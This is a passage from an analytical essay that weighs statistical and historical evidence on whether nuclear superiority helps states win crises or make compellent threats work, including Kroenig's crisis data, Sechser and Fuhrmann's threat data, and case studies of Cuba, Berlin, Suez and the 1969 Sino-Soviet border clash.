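The three later crises are also odd ones to rely on. They were the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the alarm over a NATO exercise called Able Archer in 1983, and an episode in 1984 when Washington suspected the Soviet Union of shipping MiG-21 fighters to Nicaragua. In Afghanistan, the Soviet Union had already sent troops across its border, and the United States was unlikely to threaten nuclear war to get them out. The two arsenals were also roughly equal in size. Soviet leaders feared that Able Archer might be cover for an attack, but most American officials didn't know there was a crisis until later, so it is hard to say what an American win would have meant. These three cases give little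 reason to think that a few thousand more American warheads would have changed how they ended.

### Which crises belong on the list

Glaser wanted to remove Able Archer and four other American–Soviet cases: the Congo crisis of 1964, the Cienfuegos base in 1970, the war in Angola in 1975 and the Nicaraguan MiGs. In the roundtable by Goldgeier and colleagues, he argued that a crisis between nuclear powers is not necessarily a nuclear crisis. When the stakes are low and the two sides' forces aren't fighting each other, leaders may never think about nuclear war, in which case the nuclear balance can't influence their decisions. He noted that Richard Betts had left the same five cases out of his 1987 book on nuclear blackmail.

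Kroenig replied that removing such cases would bias the test. In brinkmanship theory, a state with an inferior nuclear arsenal may back down at once, and the crisis then stays small because superiority worked. A researcher who keeps only the crises that became dangerous is selecting those in which both sides were willing to run high risks, and is discarding some of the best evidence for the theory.

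He is right about crises that stayed small because one side backed down. But his argument doesn't show that all the small crises were of this kind, and Glaser's test was partly about the stakes, which a researcher can often judge without knowing how the crisis ended. The MiG episode probably stayed small because neither superpower would have risked a nuclear war for much in Nicaragua. At Cienfuegos, the Soviet Union stopped work on the base after an American protest. It may have been avoiding a contest as the weaker power, or it may have been dropping a minor project that had become a nuisance, and a researcher can't tell which from a table of outcomes.

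Using Glaser's list would also remove two of the three crises in which the United States had fewer warheads. Afghanistan would be the only one left, so the American–Soviet comparison would effectively disappear. Anyone who accepts his objection has to rely mostly on comparisons between countries, which also differ in many other ways.

Kroenig also reran the analysis leaving out one crisis at a time, then one country at a time, and reported that the result didn't depend on any single crisis or country. Leaving out countries is a demanding test, since removing the United States eliminates at least half the confrontations. He also found that the result held in models that account for how states get into crises, and he dealt separately with opponents that have no nuclear weapons. These checks make it unlikely that the apparent advantage of superiority is due to one famous case such as Cuba. They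 don't rule out problems that affect many cases at once, such as a scoring rule that favors superior states or another advantage that most of those states share.

### Large leads and small ones

Fanlo and Sukin (2023) reported in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* that the association between superiority and victory weakens as the gap between the arsenals grows. Kroenig's theory implies nearly the opposite, that a very large lead should help more than a small one.

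They took ICB crises up to 2010 and chose a threshold of superiority, such as one side having at least twice as many warheads as the other. They excluded crises below the threshold and compared how often the superior and inferior sides won the rest. They repeated this for every possible threshold. Their models also accounted for factors such as location, the level of violence, population and whether a state had a second-strike capability.

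In the Carnegie Endowment paper, superiority had a positive and statistically significant effect when a lead of a single warhead was enough to count, which confirms Kroenig's finding on slightly longer data. The advantage disappeared among crises in which one side had at least twice as many warheads. Where the ratio was at least 18 to 1, the weaker state deterred its adversary 82 percent of the time, and where it was at least 50 to 1, the superior state always failed to achieve its goals. Sukin argues that a much weaker state often has to show more resolve because its survival is at stake. According to the article, an inferior state in such a crisis will be willing to raise the risk of war.

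The claim that large leads do harm is less certain than the claim that they don't help. Each higher threshold leaves fewer cases, and the ones with the largest gaps are unusual. The Soviet Union had far more than fifty times as many warheads as China when their troops fought on the Ussuri River in 1969. Kroenig counts that crisis as a Soviet victory because China eventually agreed to talks, so on his scoring, states with leads that large don't always fail. Fanlo and Sukin tried six ways of scoring outcomes and choosing cases, including one designed to match Kroenig's treatment of the Ussuri clash and the Korean War, and found no advantage from large leads under any of them. They also repeated the analysis with a method better suited to small samples.

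Their more modest result is still awkward for Kroenig's theory. If the advantage disappears when crises with a ratio below two to one are dropped, those crises must account for much of it. Yet in those crises a warhead count is the poorest guide to who would suffer more in a war. Kroenig conceded in the roundtable by Goldgeier and colleagues that when numbers are basically even, as between the United States and Russia since the mid-1970s, a detailed calculation would probably not show which state had the advantage. His concession doesn't cover ratios just under two to one, but an edge of 10 or 20 percent should make little difference to the expected damage. If states with such an edge won more often, the likelier explanations are chance or something else about those states.

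One could defend Kroenig by saying that large leads deter most weaker states from entering a crisis, and that the few that enter anyway are the ones with the most at stake or the strongest nerves. This is possible, but it would mean that the 54 and 15 percent win rates in Kroenig's data don't measure how much superiority helps.

### A nearly complete set of cases

Most statistical studies use a sample to draw conclusions about a larger population, but Kroenig's twenty crises are nearly all the crises between nuclear powers in the period. Researchers therefore cannot reduce the uncertainty by collecting more cases from the same years.

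Given his scoring, it is therefore certain that superior states won more often than inferior ones between 1945 and 2001. The p-value is used to judge whether luck could have produced the difference. Crises depend on accidents and individual judgements, and the record would be different if a few crises had gone the other way. Ruiz and Preble (2026) make a stronger objection in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*. They argue against treating singular crises as interchangeable data points, because that leaves out the personalities, miscalculations and contingencies that determined how each one ended.

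Their objection doesn't rule out statistics altogether. A medical trial can show that a drug works on average even though every patient is different, because it assigns the drug at random and has enough patients for the differences to even out. But countries didn't get their warheads at random, and 26 confrontations, half of them between the same two countries, are too few for the effects of personalities and accidents to even out.

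Within a small and nearly complete set of crises, the side with more warheads got what it wanted more often than its opponent. This association is probably not due to chance alone, although it is weaker than a p-value of 0.004 suggests. The 26 confrontations can't show whether the warheads caused the victories.

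## Statistics of compellent threats

Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether a government that threatens force to back a demand is more likely to get what it wants without fighting if it has nuclear weapons. To answer this, they needed a list of threats rather than crises.

### Why they set the crisis data aside

Earlier studies of coercion mostly took their cases from ICB or from the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) data, a catalogue of incidents in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann report that roughly 85 percent of the ICB observations and about 90 percent of the MID disputes contain no coercive threat. Many of those MID disputes are border clashes or quarrels over trespassing fishing boats.

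These datasets also mix up threats that worked with wars that the threatening side won. In 1990 the United States and its allies demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait. Iraq refused, and the coalition drove the Iraqi army out in early 1991. Many studies count this as an American crisis victory, but the coercion failed, because the threat was meant to get Iraq out without a war.

Sechser had already built the MCT dataset to avoid both problems. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) defines a compellent threat as an explicit demand by one state that another change the status quo in some material way, backed by a threat of military force. The threat can be verbal or consist of troop movements that coincide with the demand.

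Many borderline cases depend on the word "material." In 1950 Chinese premier Zhou Enlai warned the United States not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. Some scholars call this compellence because American leaders had already decided to cross, but Sechser excludes it because the troops hadn't yet moved. In 1996 Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on a disputed islet, and each told the other to drop its claim. Sechser excludes this case too, because either country could have complied by doing nothing. He also excludes threats between states already at war, threats against rebel or terrorist groups, and demands that the challenger never spelled out.

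The last exclusion could matter for nuclear weapons, because a very powerful state might only need to hint. Sechser thinks the problem is small for compellence, since it is hard to hint at a demand for a specific action. He includes threats that were probably bluffs, because a bluff is often obvious only afterwards.

Some of the 210 episodes have several challengers, so there are 242 challenger–target pairs. Even under a generous matching rule, Sechser found a counterpart in MCT for only 117 of the 435 ICB crises from the same years. Studies based on MCT therefore cover largely different events from those based on ICB.

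### How often the threats worked

Sechser found that targets complied fully in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41 percent. Some complied only after fighting had begun. In 1968 Czechoslovakia reversed its political reforms, as the Soviet Union had demanded, but only after Soviet troops invaded. Sechser and Fuhrmann use a stricter definition, under which a threat succeeds only if the target meets every demand and the challenger doesn't have to use force. By that standard the Soviet threat failed, and the overall success rate falls to a little over 30 percent.

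Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 percent of the time and other challengers 32 percent. In a regression that controls for the conventional balance, the stakes and the history between the two states, the predicted chance of success is 41 percent for a non-nuclear challenger and 29 percent for a nuclear one, a difference that is not statistically significant.

Sechser and Fuhrmann then tried other measures of nuclear strength:

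- the number of warheads the challenger had
- whether it had more than the target
- the ratio between the two arsenals
- the difference between them

None of these was clearly related to success. The result changed little when they counted threats as successful despite limited fighting (fewer than 100 deaths on the target's side), and when they also accepted partial compliance.

If every challenger–target pair were independent, a rough calculation from the published success rates would put the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between about 25 percentage points worse for nuclear challengers and about 1 point better. A large average advantage for nuclear challengers therefore looks unlikely.

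Some of the pairs are not independent. Perkovich (2017) noted in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of the book, that three of the ten successes are the same event. In 1994 the United States, Britain and France jointly demanded that Bosnian Serb forces withdraw their heavy artillery from Sarajevo. Several failed threats were also joint, so counting each joint threat once gives almost the same success rate, 8 in 42, or 19 percent.

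The result depends more on which countries are counted as nuclear challengers. Israel and South Africa account for 11 of the 41 failures and had no successes. South Africa kept its bombs secret until 1993, after it had dismantled them, and Israel has never officially confirmed that it has any. A target can hardly give in to a weapon it doesn't know about, although neighbouring governments may have suspected that the weapons existed. Without these two countries, nuclear challengers succeeded in 10 of 40 cases, or 25 percent. The interval for the difference then runs from about 22 percentage points worse to 8 points better. The estimate is still slightly negative, but the interval allows for a modest benefit from openly held weapons.

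The comparison group of non-nuclear challengers is also unusual. MCT has more threats from 1935–39 than from any other five-year period, because Germany and Japan repeatedly made demands on states such as Czechoslovakia and China. Those years might partly explain the high success rate of non-nuclear challengers, but Sechser and Fuhrmann found similar results when they repeated the analysis on threats made after 1945.

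### Shows of force

Only visible military demonstrations, such as troop mobilisations or exercises, consistently predicted success. By Sechser's broader definition of success, 50 percent of threats with a demonstration succeeded, compared with 12.5 percent of those without one.

A demonstration may persuade the target that the challenger is serious. But governments are more likely to mobilise when they already mean to fight, and the target may be responding to other signs of that intention. The fourfold difference probably reflects both.

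Controlling for demonstrations could also hide part of the effect of nuclear weapons, if the weapons made a government bold enough to mobilise and the mobilisation made the target give way. Sechser and Fuhrmann reran their models without the variable and got similar results. They also found that nuclear challengers made demonstrations 78 percent of the time and other challengers 74 percent.

They take this as evidence against brinkmanship theory, in which a state more tolerant of nuclear risk should push harder. It is some evidence, but the measure is crude. An exercise near a border and a worldwide nuclear alert each count as one demonstration, although they carry very different risks of nuclear war.

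Perkovich reports that Sechser and Fuhrmann's book also examines 348 territorial disputes between 1919 and 1995, whether or not anyone had made a demand backed by force. Nuclear states won concessions at a rate of 35 percent and non-nuclear states at 36 percent. If nuclear weapons worked mainly through unspoken pressure, one would expect nuclear states to win concessions more often, at least over territory.

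### Seven threats against nuclear-armed targets

*Standoffs* lists every threat by a nuclear-armed challenger, 10 successes and 41 failures. Most of the targets had no nuclear weapons. The two lists include seven threats in which both sides were nuclear powers. The last column of the table gives the winner of the corresponding ICB crisis, as Sechser and Fuhrmann reported it in a 2013 blog post.

| Year | Challenger and target | Demand | Did the target comply without force? | Crisis winner in ICB |
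|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Soviet Union, Britain | Withdraw from the Suez canal region | Yes | United States and Soviet Union |
| 1962 | United States, Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Yes | United States |
| 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Withdraw from Zhenbao Island | No | None |
| 1969 | Soviet Union, China | Negotiate over the border | No | None |
| 1970 | United States, Soviet Union | Stop building a submarine base in Cuba | Yes | United States |
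| 1979 | Soviet Union, China | Withdraw from Vietnam | No | Not among Kroenig's twenty crises |
| 2001 | India, Pakistan | Suppress terrorist organisations | No | India |

Three of the seven threats succeeded (43 percent), compared with 16 percent of those that nuclear states made against targets without nuclear weapons. Seven threats are too few to show that nuclear-armed targets are easier to coerce. The confidence interval runs from 10 to 82 percent, and a difference this large in that direction would arise by chance about one time in eight. One failure is also debatable, because China agreed to border talks in 1969 after minor combat. Sechser and Fuhrmann recode that threat as a success under their looser definition, which would raise the count to four of seven.

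The challenger apparently had more warheads in all seven cases. The ranking is clear for the first six but less clear for India and Pakistan, because both arsenals were small and secret. Sechser and Fuhrmann treat India as the superior side in 2001.

MCT therefore cannot be used to compare superior and inferior challengers when both sides have nuclear weapons. Researchers can calculate how often the superior side's threats worked, but it contains no threats by the inferior side.

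The gap also affects the wider analysis, because whether a challenger was superior is almost the same variable as whether it had nuclear weapons. A nuclear challenger always has more warheads than a non-nuclear target, and in these seven cases it also had more than its nuclear-armed target. The measures based on warhead numbers do separate large arsenals from small ones, but in 44 of the 51 cases they compare one state's arsenal with zero. Sechser and Fuhrmann's conclusion that superiority doesn't help is therefore mostly about nuclear states facing non-nuclear ones, which is not the main subject of Kroenig's article.

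Khrushchev's 1958 ultimatum over West Berlin is missing from both lists. According to Perkovich, the book discusses it in a later chapter as a failure of nuclear coercion. MCT may omit it because Khrushchev threatened to hand control of the access routes to East Germany without explicitly threatening to attack. If counted as a threat against the United States, it would be a demand by the side with fewer warheads, and it failed, as Kroenig's theory would predict, though one case is weak evidence. Its absence is part of why the data contain no challengers with fewer warheads than their targets.

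Threats between nuclear powers are rare because the limited military options that *Threading the Needle* calls for are hard to find. Holding forces back to avoid escalation makes success less likely, and the target can make such options even harder to find by adopting a posture that threatens early nuclear use. Governments that understand this will rarely see a promising opportunity to make demands.

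The results are also limited because, as Sechser and Fuhrmann note in *Standoffs*, states have rarely threatened explicitly to use nuclear weapons in support of a compellent demand. They describe the nuclear threats over Suez and Cuba as implied, and find none in the other successful cases. Kroenig (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, disagrees about Suez and calls Khrushchev's nuclear threats there explicit. Sechser and Fuhrmann's statistics therefore test whether having nuclear weapons gives a state's ordinary military threats more weight. They can't show how often an open nuclear ultimatum would work, because almost nobody has tried one.

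### The 2013 exchange

In March 2013 *Duck of Minerva* invited Kroenig and the team of Sechser and Fuhrmann to criticise each other's articles. Kroenig (2013) began by attacking the MCT data. He argued that a new dataset should broadly agree with established measures of the same thing, but that almost nothing except shows of force predicted success in the main table of Sechser and Fuhrmann's article. Results in their online appendix seemed to favour the weak. He counted 10 of 29 models in which having nuclear weapons significantly reduced a challenger's chances, and he thought biased coding was a more likely explanation than weakness being an asset.

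The simple percentages in Sechser's 2011 article look odd because challengers that outspent their targets on the military succeeded less often (36 percent of the time) than the rest (60 percent).

Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, replied that researchers should judge data by how they were collected, not by whether the results are welcome. They added that a weak state has good reasons to resist a powerful one because giving in could damage its reputation or its leader's position at home. Kroenig answered that powerful states have reputations and domestic politics too.

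The result is odd enough to justify rechecking the coding, but Kroenig's posts did not identify a threat that Sechser had scored wrongly. A simpler explanation for the pattern is that strong states can risk making demands that the target will probably refuse, because they can fight or drop the matter if the threat fails. A weak state takes a bigger risk by threatening anyone and may do so only when it expects to succeed. A low success rate would then be a poor measure of a strong state's leverage.

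Kroenig's other main criticism was that Sechser and Fuhrmann had ignored fifty years of work on brinkmanship. Everyone agrees that it is hard to credibly threaten a deliberate nuclear attack over a border dispute, but Kroenig wrote that nuclear deterrence theory "does not stop with credibility problems; it begins there." Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that other scholars had suggested ways to make such threats credible but had not shown that they worked in practice. The similar rates of military demonstrations in their book support that reply, though the measure is limited.

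Sechser and Fuhrmann made their own case against Kroenig's article in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part II*. They wrote that, by ICB's scoring, the side with nuclear superiority won only 10 of Kroenig's 20 crises, no better than chance.

Kroenig correctly pointed out that in many crises nobody wins. By his count, at least one superior state achieved its goals in 55 percent of the crises, and at least one inferior state did in 20 percent. Sechser and Fuhrmann's own table lists eight crises without a winner. In the other twelve, the superior side won ten and the inferior side two, a split with a p-value of about 0.04.

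They also criticised Kroenig for counting each confrontation twice and for errors in the variable he used to group related observations. Correcting those errors weakened his main results but didn't remove them.

A more serious disagreement was over whether to count allies' arsenals. Kroenig had scored the Soviet Union as superior to Britain and France in the Berlin Wall crisis, although both were American allies and Moscow had to take American weapons into account. When Sechser and Fuhrmann included allied arsenals, the advantage of superiority disappeared.

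Kroenig objected that this rule fails for Suez in 1956, where it would count American warheads on Britain's side even though the United States opposed the British and French intervention and pressed both countries to withdraw. Both sides of this debate have a good example, and no single rule fits both crises. More usefully, Kroenig also reran the analysis without the states that had a nuclear-armed protector, and his main findings held.

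### Whether the results contradict each other

Sechser and Fuhrmann also objected that many of the victories Kroenig counted were successes for deterrence. In 1995 and 1996 China held military exercises to discourage Taiwan from moving towards independence, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier and other ships. Kroenig counts the crisis as an American victory. If American nuclear weapons mattered at all, they helped to prevent an attack rather than force China to give anything up. In the Congo in 1964, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. Kroenig counts this as an American victory too, although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union.

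Kroenig replied that the line between deterrence and compellence is often unclear, even for the Cuban missile crisis. He thought it better to study every serious confrontation between nuclear powers than to discard some because of a label. Under Sechser's rule, Cuba does count as compellence, since the missiles were already there and the United States wanted them removed. Kroenig's broader approach still makes sense for finding out whether superiority helps in any way.

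Of the ten crises that Sechser and Fuhrmann list as victories for the superior side, only Suez, Cuba and Cienfuegos match a successful compellent threat against another nuclear power in MCT. In a fourth, in 2001, India's demand failed, but ICB records India as the winner of the crisis. MCT records no compellent threat between nuclear powers in the other six. Superior states could therefore win most of their crises even if nuclear weapons did not make their compellent threats more effective.

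The findings conflict more when non-nuclear states are included. Kroenig reports that superiority also predicts crisis victory in a sample of all states, while in MCT nuclear challengers do no better against non-nuclear targets. This is probably partly because crisis data include victories won by force. In 1982, for example, Argentina refused a British demand to withdraw from the Falklands, so the threat failed, but Britain then retook the islands by force.

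Kroenig's theory implies that a larger arsenal should help a state make demands as well as resist them, at least when the stakes are similar. MCT can't be used to test this among nuclear powers because it includes no demands by the inferior side.

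## Case histories and the scoring of Cuba, Berlin, Suez and the Sino-Soviet clash

Statistics can't show whether more warheads caused any of the victories in the crisis data, so historians look for that link in documents. They ask whether leaders knew the nuclear balance, whether they mentioned it before deciding, and whether the officials who found it reassuring argued for more dangerous steps than the others.

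The evidence is best for Cuba, because Kennedy secretly taped his meetings. For other crises, historians rely on minutes, memos and memoirs, most of them American. Even tapes have limits, since deterrence depends on fear, resolve and assurance, which Gavin (2019), in *Forum 21*, noted are psychological and hard to observe. A president who takes his country's superiority for granted may never mention it, and an adviser who does mention it may be using it to support something he already wanted.

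Four studies from the 1980s draw different conclusions from this kind of evidence. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, argued in *The Unimpressive Record of Atomic Diplomacy* (1984) that nuclear threats had achieved very little for anyone. Truman, for instance, claimed in 1952 that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum that got Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946, but nobody has found such a message. In *Nuclear Fallacy* (1987), Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, reviewed the crises in which American leaders had considered or hinted at using nuclear weapons. He too concluded that nuclear threats had not decided the outcomes.

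Richard Betts covered many of the same crises in *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (1987) and was less dismissive, because he thought some of the threats had probably had an effect. He also found that American presidents in the years of great superiority had felt much less safe than people later assumed. In a 1985 article on nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis, Marc Trachtenberg considered Washington and Moscow separately and reached different conclusions about each.

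Bundy and Betts disagree partly because they asked different questions. Bundy mostly asked whether a threat had caused the outcome, while Betts also asked what had made leaders willing to threaten. A president's arsenal could make him more willing to threaten even if the threat then had no effect.

The table below shows how the four disputed crises appear in the two kinds of data. The winners are those Kroenig recorded, and the threats are those between nuclear powers that *Standoffs* lists from MCT.

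| Crisis | Winner | Compellent threat |
|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | United States | American, successful |
| Berlin, 1961 | Soviet Union | None |
| Suez, 1956 | United States and Soviet Union | Soviet against Britain, successful |
| Sino-Soviet border, 1969 | Soviet Union | Two Soviet, both failed |

### Cuba, 1962

On 16 October 1962, the first day of the White House meetings, Secretary of State Dean Rusk passed on the CIA director's suggestion that Khrushchev knew the United States had substantial nuclear superiority and might want Americans to live with the kind of fear his own country already did. Later in the crisis General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara that the United States had the strategic advantage and that this was no time to run scared.

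Taylor's note is the better evidence that superiority stiffened American resolve. Rusk was trying to explain why the missiles were in Cuba, and if he was right, American superiority helped to cause the crisis. Taylor was arguing that superiority justified a tougher policy. But Kennedy rejected the advice that relied most on superiority, choosing a blockade and then a deal over the air strikes that Taylor and the other chiefs favoured.

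Kennedy doubted that the numbers mattered much. When his advisers discussed what the missiles in Cuba added to Soviet strength, he said the Soviets had "enough to blow us up now anyway." The United States could have launched between 1,000 and 2,000 warheads at the Soviet Union, which had only 38 intercontinental missiles and about 160 bombers able to strike back. Yet in 1961 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had told Kennedy to expect some Soviet long-range weapons to hit the United States even if it struck first.

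In 1982 six veterans of the Cuban missile crisis, including McNamara, Rusk and Bundy, wrote that nuclear superiority had not been a critical factor and that none of them had reviewed the nuclear balance for comfort. They credited American conventional superiority around Cuba. Their statement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Rusk had raised the subject of nuclear superiority on the first day of the crisis. McNamara and Bundy were also publicly arguing in 1982 that the United States should rely less on nuclear weapons, which gave them a reason to remember the crisis this way. Even if superiority was not critical, it could still have had some influence.

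Trachtenberg agreed that nobody in Kennedy's group seemed to have taken a tough line because of a count of weapons, but he thought the balance had probably mattered more in Moscow. American strategic forces went to DEFCON 2, one level below general war, on 24 October, and he could find no comparable Soviet preparations. He took this as a sign that Soviet leaders felt their inferiority. If so, superiority worked by making war look worse to the weaker side rather than by emboldening the stronger one. But Khrushchev could not defend Cuba with conventional forces and may have decided early on not to fight for it. That would also explain the lack of Soviet preparations, since an alert would only have added danger.

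Both data sets count the outcome as an American success. But Kennedy also promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. In Trager, Beardsley and colleagues (2020), *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, Kyle Beardsley suggested that if one starts from the situation before Soviet missiles arrived in Cuba, the Soviet Union could instead be seen as the challenger, which successfully pressed the United States for both concessions.

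That reading goes too far, because Khrushchev had shipped the missiles in secret and only asked for the Jupiters on 27 October, when he was looking for a way out. Calling the outcome a compromise is more reasonable. The Soviet Union lost its missiles in Cuba but got a public US pledge not to invade the island and a private assurance that the Jupiters would be removed from Turkey. A scorer who knew only the public terms would have missed the assurance about the Jupiters.

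Dan Reiter, another reviewer, thought the American threat had worked partly because the United States was asking for a return to the earlier status quo, a Cuba without nuclear weapons. He also pointed out that even Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that brinkmanship probably played some role in Cuba, though they resist drawing a general lesson from it. Few scholars, then, claim that nuclear danger was irrelevant in October 1962, but it is much less clear that having more warheads gave Kennedy an advantage.

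### Berlin, 1961

At Vienna in June 1961, Khrushchev renewed his demand for a German peace treaty that would end Western rights in Berlin, and set a year-end deadline. Kennedy answered in July with a military build-up and a promise to defend West Berlin. East Germany began building the Wall in August, and Khrushchev withdrew the deadline in October.

The score for the Berlin crisis depends on what the Soviet Union wanted. It won if its basic goal was to stop East Germans leaving through Berlin, but lost if the goal was to push the Western powers out, which is why some historians call the crisis an American success. Kennedy had committed himself to the Western presence in the city, access to it and the freedom of West Berlin, and he preserved all three. He had not promised to keep the border inside the city open, and he privately preferred a wall to a war. Both sides arguably reached their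 basic goals.

Gavin, in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*, describes Kennedy at his family's house on the weekend of 21 July, reading papers on whether to mobilise more conventional and nuclear forces. That month Kennedy also received a paper by Schelling, who argued that if the United States used nuclear weapons over Berlin at all, it should do so to make Soviet leaders fear a general war, not to destroy tactical targets. White House staff also studied a small first strike on Soviet long-range forces. So some officials examined what superiority might allow, but there is no sign that what they found gave Kennedy much confidence.

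Khrushchev's threats were largely about conventional forces. According to *Threading the Needle*, he told the American envoy John McCloy that he would match each Western division in Germany with two of his own, and would field 150 to 200 divisions if necessary. The best-known American statement about nuclear superiority came too late to explain his retreat. Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric announced on 21 October that the United States could absorb a surprise attack and still inflict enormous damage, but Khrushchev had dropped his deadline four days earlier. The nuclear balance may still have influenced him, because he already knew his nuclear forces were weak.

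Scoring Berlin as a Western victory would weaken the case for superiority in Kroenig's data, because the crisis is counted as three pairs, with the United States, Britain and France each facing the Soviet Union. The American pair would become a win for the superior side, but the British and French pairs would become wins for states with far fewer warheads than their opponent. Superior states would then lead by 12 wins to 4 instead of 13 to 3. If the three allies were counted as one side, a Western victory would strengthen the case instead, giving 12 to 2 rather than 11 to 3.

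### Suez, 1956

Britain and France attacked Egypt in the autumn of 1956, after it nationalised the Suez Canal. On 5 November the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to the British prime minister, Anthony Eden. Bulganin asked what position Britain would be in if a stronger state attacked it with modern weapons of destruction, and mentioned rockets. The next day the British cabinet agreed to a ceasefire, and the last British and French troops left before the end of December.

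The order of events fits a successful nuclear threat, but American pressure explains the outcome better. Britain faced a run on the pound and needed emergency loans, which Washington would not support until Britain backed down. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor, told his colleagues that the country could not stand the losses. The pressure continued after the ceasefire, when Britain still hoped to keep troops at the canal, and helps explain why the troops left altogether.

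The Soviet threat was also weaker than it sounded. The Soviet Union's nuclear missile in 1956 had a range of about 1,200 kilometres, too short to reach London from Soviet territory. Eisenhower made clear that the United States would respond to an attack on its allies. Soviet leaders wrote their letters only after it was obvious that the United States opposed the invasion, when a threat probably carried little risk and might improve Soviet standing in the Arab world.

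Even so, both data sets count Suez as a Soviet success, because the Soviet Union wanted Britain out of Egypt and demanded that it leave, and Britain left. Neither scoring rule requires the threat to have caused the result. Including Suez therefore makes nuclear compellence look more successful than it was and adds a victory for the side with more warheads, although the decisive pressure was a refusal to lend money.

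### The Sino-Soviet border, 1969

In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri River. The Soviet Union responded with artillery, built up its forces and demanded border talks. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites. Chinese premier Zhou Enlai met the Soviet premier in September. Talks opened in October, after many Chinese leaders had left Beijing for fear of a surprise attack.

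Kroenig has a reasonable case for calling this a Soviet victory. The Soviet Union wanted the attacks to stop and China to negotiate, and it got both. The nuclear threat probably helped, since the Chinese leaders behaved as if they took it seriously. But Soviet conventional forces were also threatening them, and another bloody border clash had taken place in Xinjiang in August, so it is hard to say how much of the pressure was nuclear.

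MCT's coding of the threats as failures is just as defensible. China did not give up Zhenbao, and a 1991 border agreement recognised the island as Chinese. China agreed to talk only after the two armies had fought, so the threats do not meet the rule that a successful threat must work without force. The talks then settled nothing for years. In ICB, neither country is coded as winning.

What this crisis shows about nuclear superiority also depends on the starting date. From August on, the Soviet Union, by far the stronger nuclear power, frightened China into talks. But China had attacked first, in March, and overwhelming Soviet superiority had not prevented it. The outcome column in a crisis data set records only what happened once the crisis was under way.

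### Rescoring the pairs

Kroenig's data also include the 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo, which he scores as an American victory although the United States had demanded nothing from the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders may have held back because they were weaker, but they had little at stake, and a larger arsenal probably would not have changed their response.

The following calculation, which is not in any of the published articles, shows how much these arguments matter for the overall result. It starts from the 16 pairs with a single winner and makes the changes cumulatively, one at a time. The p-values treat every remaining pair as an independent coin toss, which overstates the strength of the evidence.

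| Change | Superior wins : inferior wins | Superior side's share | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 : 3 | 81% | 0.02 |
| Drop Congo and the British and French pairs in Berlin | 10 : 3 | 77% | 0.09 |
| Drop the American–Soviet pair in Berlin | 10 : 2 | 83% | 0.04 |
| Drop the British–Soviet pair in Suez | 9 : 2 | 82% | 0.07 |
| Score 1969 as a stalemate | 8 : 2 | 80% | 0.11 |
| Score Cuba as a compromise | 7 : 2 | 78% | 0.18 |

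The p-value crosses 0.05 three times, so defensible choices can make the result either significant or not significant at that threshold. But the superior side's share starts at 81 percent and stays between 77 and 83 percent throughout. The p-value rises mainly because fewer cases remain.

This doesn't make the share reliable. With nine pairs, a 78 percent success rate is compatible with anything from about 40 to 97 percent. The changes are also lopsided. Six of the seven pairs removed between the first row and the last are victories for the superior side, and the inferior side's two remaining victories have not been checked in the same way here. Scoring Berlin as a single Western victory, instead of dropping it, would give 11 to 2 after removing Congo, with a p-value of 0.02.

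### Whether to count such events at all

In 2014 H-Diplo, an online network for diplomatic historians, hosted a debate about the two 2013 articles, which Gavin opened with a long critique. Fuhrmann, Kroenig and Sechser had disagreed about nuclear weapons in those articles, but they defended their methods together in *The Case for Using Statistics to Study Nuclear Security* (2014). They argued that qualitative methods are poorly equipped to assess causes and that outsiders can't always check them. They also warned that a lack of evidence for an influence doesn't prove there was none. That warning applies to Cuba, where the sceptics rely heavily on what Kennedy's advisers did not say.

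Gavin (2014), in *What We Do, and Why it Matters*, answered that averages are useful for a question like whether smoking causes cancer, where there are many similar cases. For nuclear crises, he worried more about the outliers. He treated the Berlin and Cuba confrontations as a single standoff from 1958 to 1962, the most dangerous of the nuclear age. It should have been the easiest case for the theories to explain, but he thought they could not even specify it properly. He was little reassured by their success with disputes over places like Haiti, where nuclear weapons may have played no part.

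He also doubted that a crisis should count as a single observation. Kennedy had almost two weeks to learn and adapt in October 1962, and he ended with a policy that few of his advisers would have proposed on the first day. The nuclear balance was the same throughout, so it can't explain why the policy changed, but it could still have limited the options Kennedy was willing to consider.

Gavin pointed out that all three authors had used case studies in earlier work to show how causes worked. He has the stronger argument about crises between nuclear powers, because the scores depend on historical judgements like those about Berlin and 1969, and there are too few cases for mistakes to cancel out. But historians who read the same documents also disagree, as Bundy and Betts did, and a study of one crisis can't show how often its pattern occurs. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2014), responding to a follow-up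 symposium, acknowledged that understanding of the politics of nuclear weapons was still surprisingly tenuous.

### Different kinds of nuclear crisis

In *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald offered a way to explain some of this disagreement. They sorted crises by whether either side has, and sees, a strong reason to use nuclear weapons first, and by whether leaders can control escalation. A side might have such a reason, for example, if striking first could destroy most of the enemy's arsenal or if it would otherwise lose a conventional war. Control depends on things like command arrangements, clear red lines and good communications.

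| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders can't fully control it |
|---|---|---|
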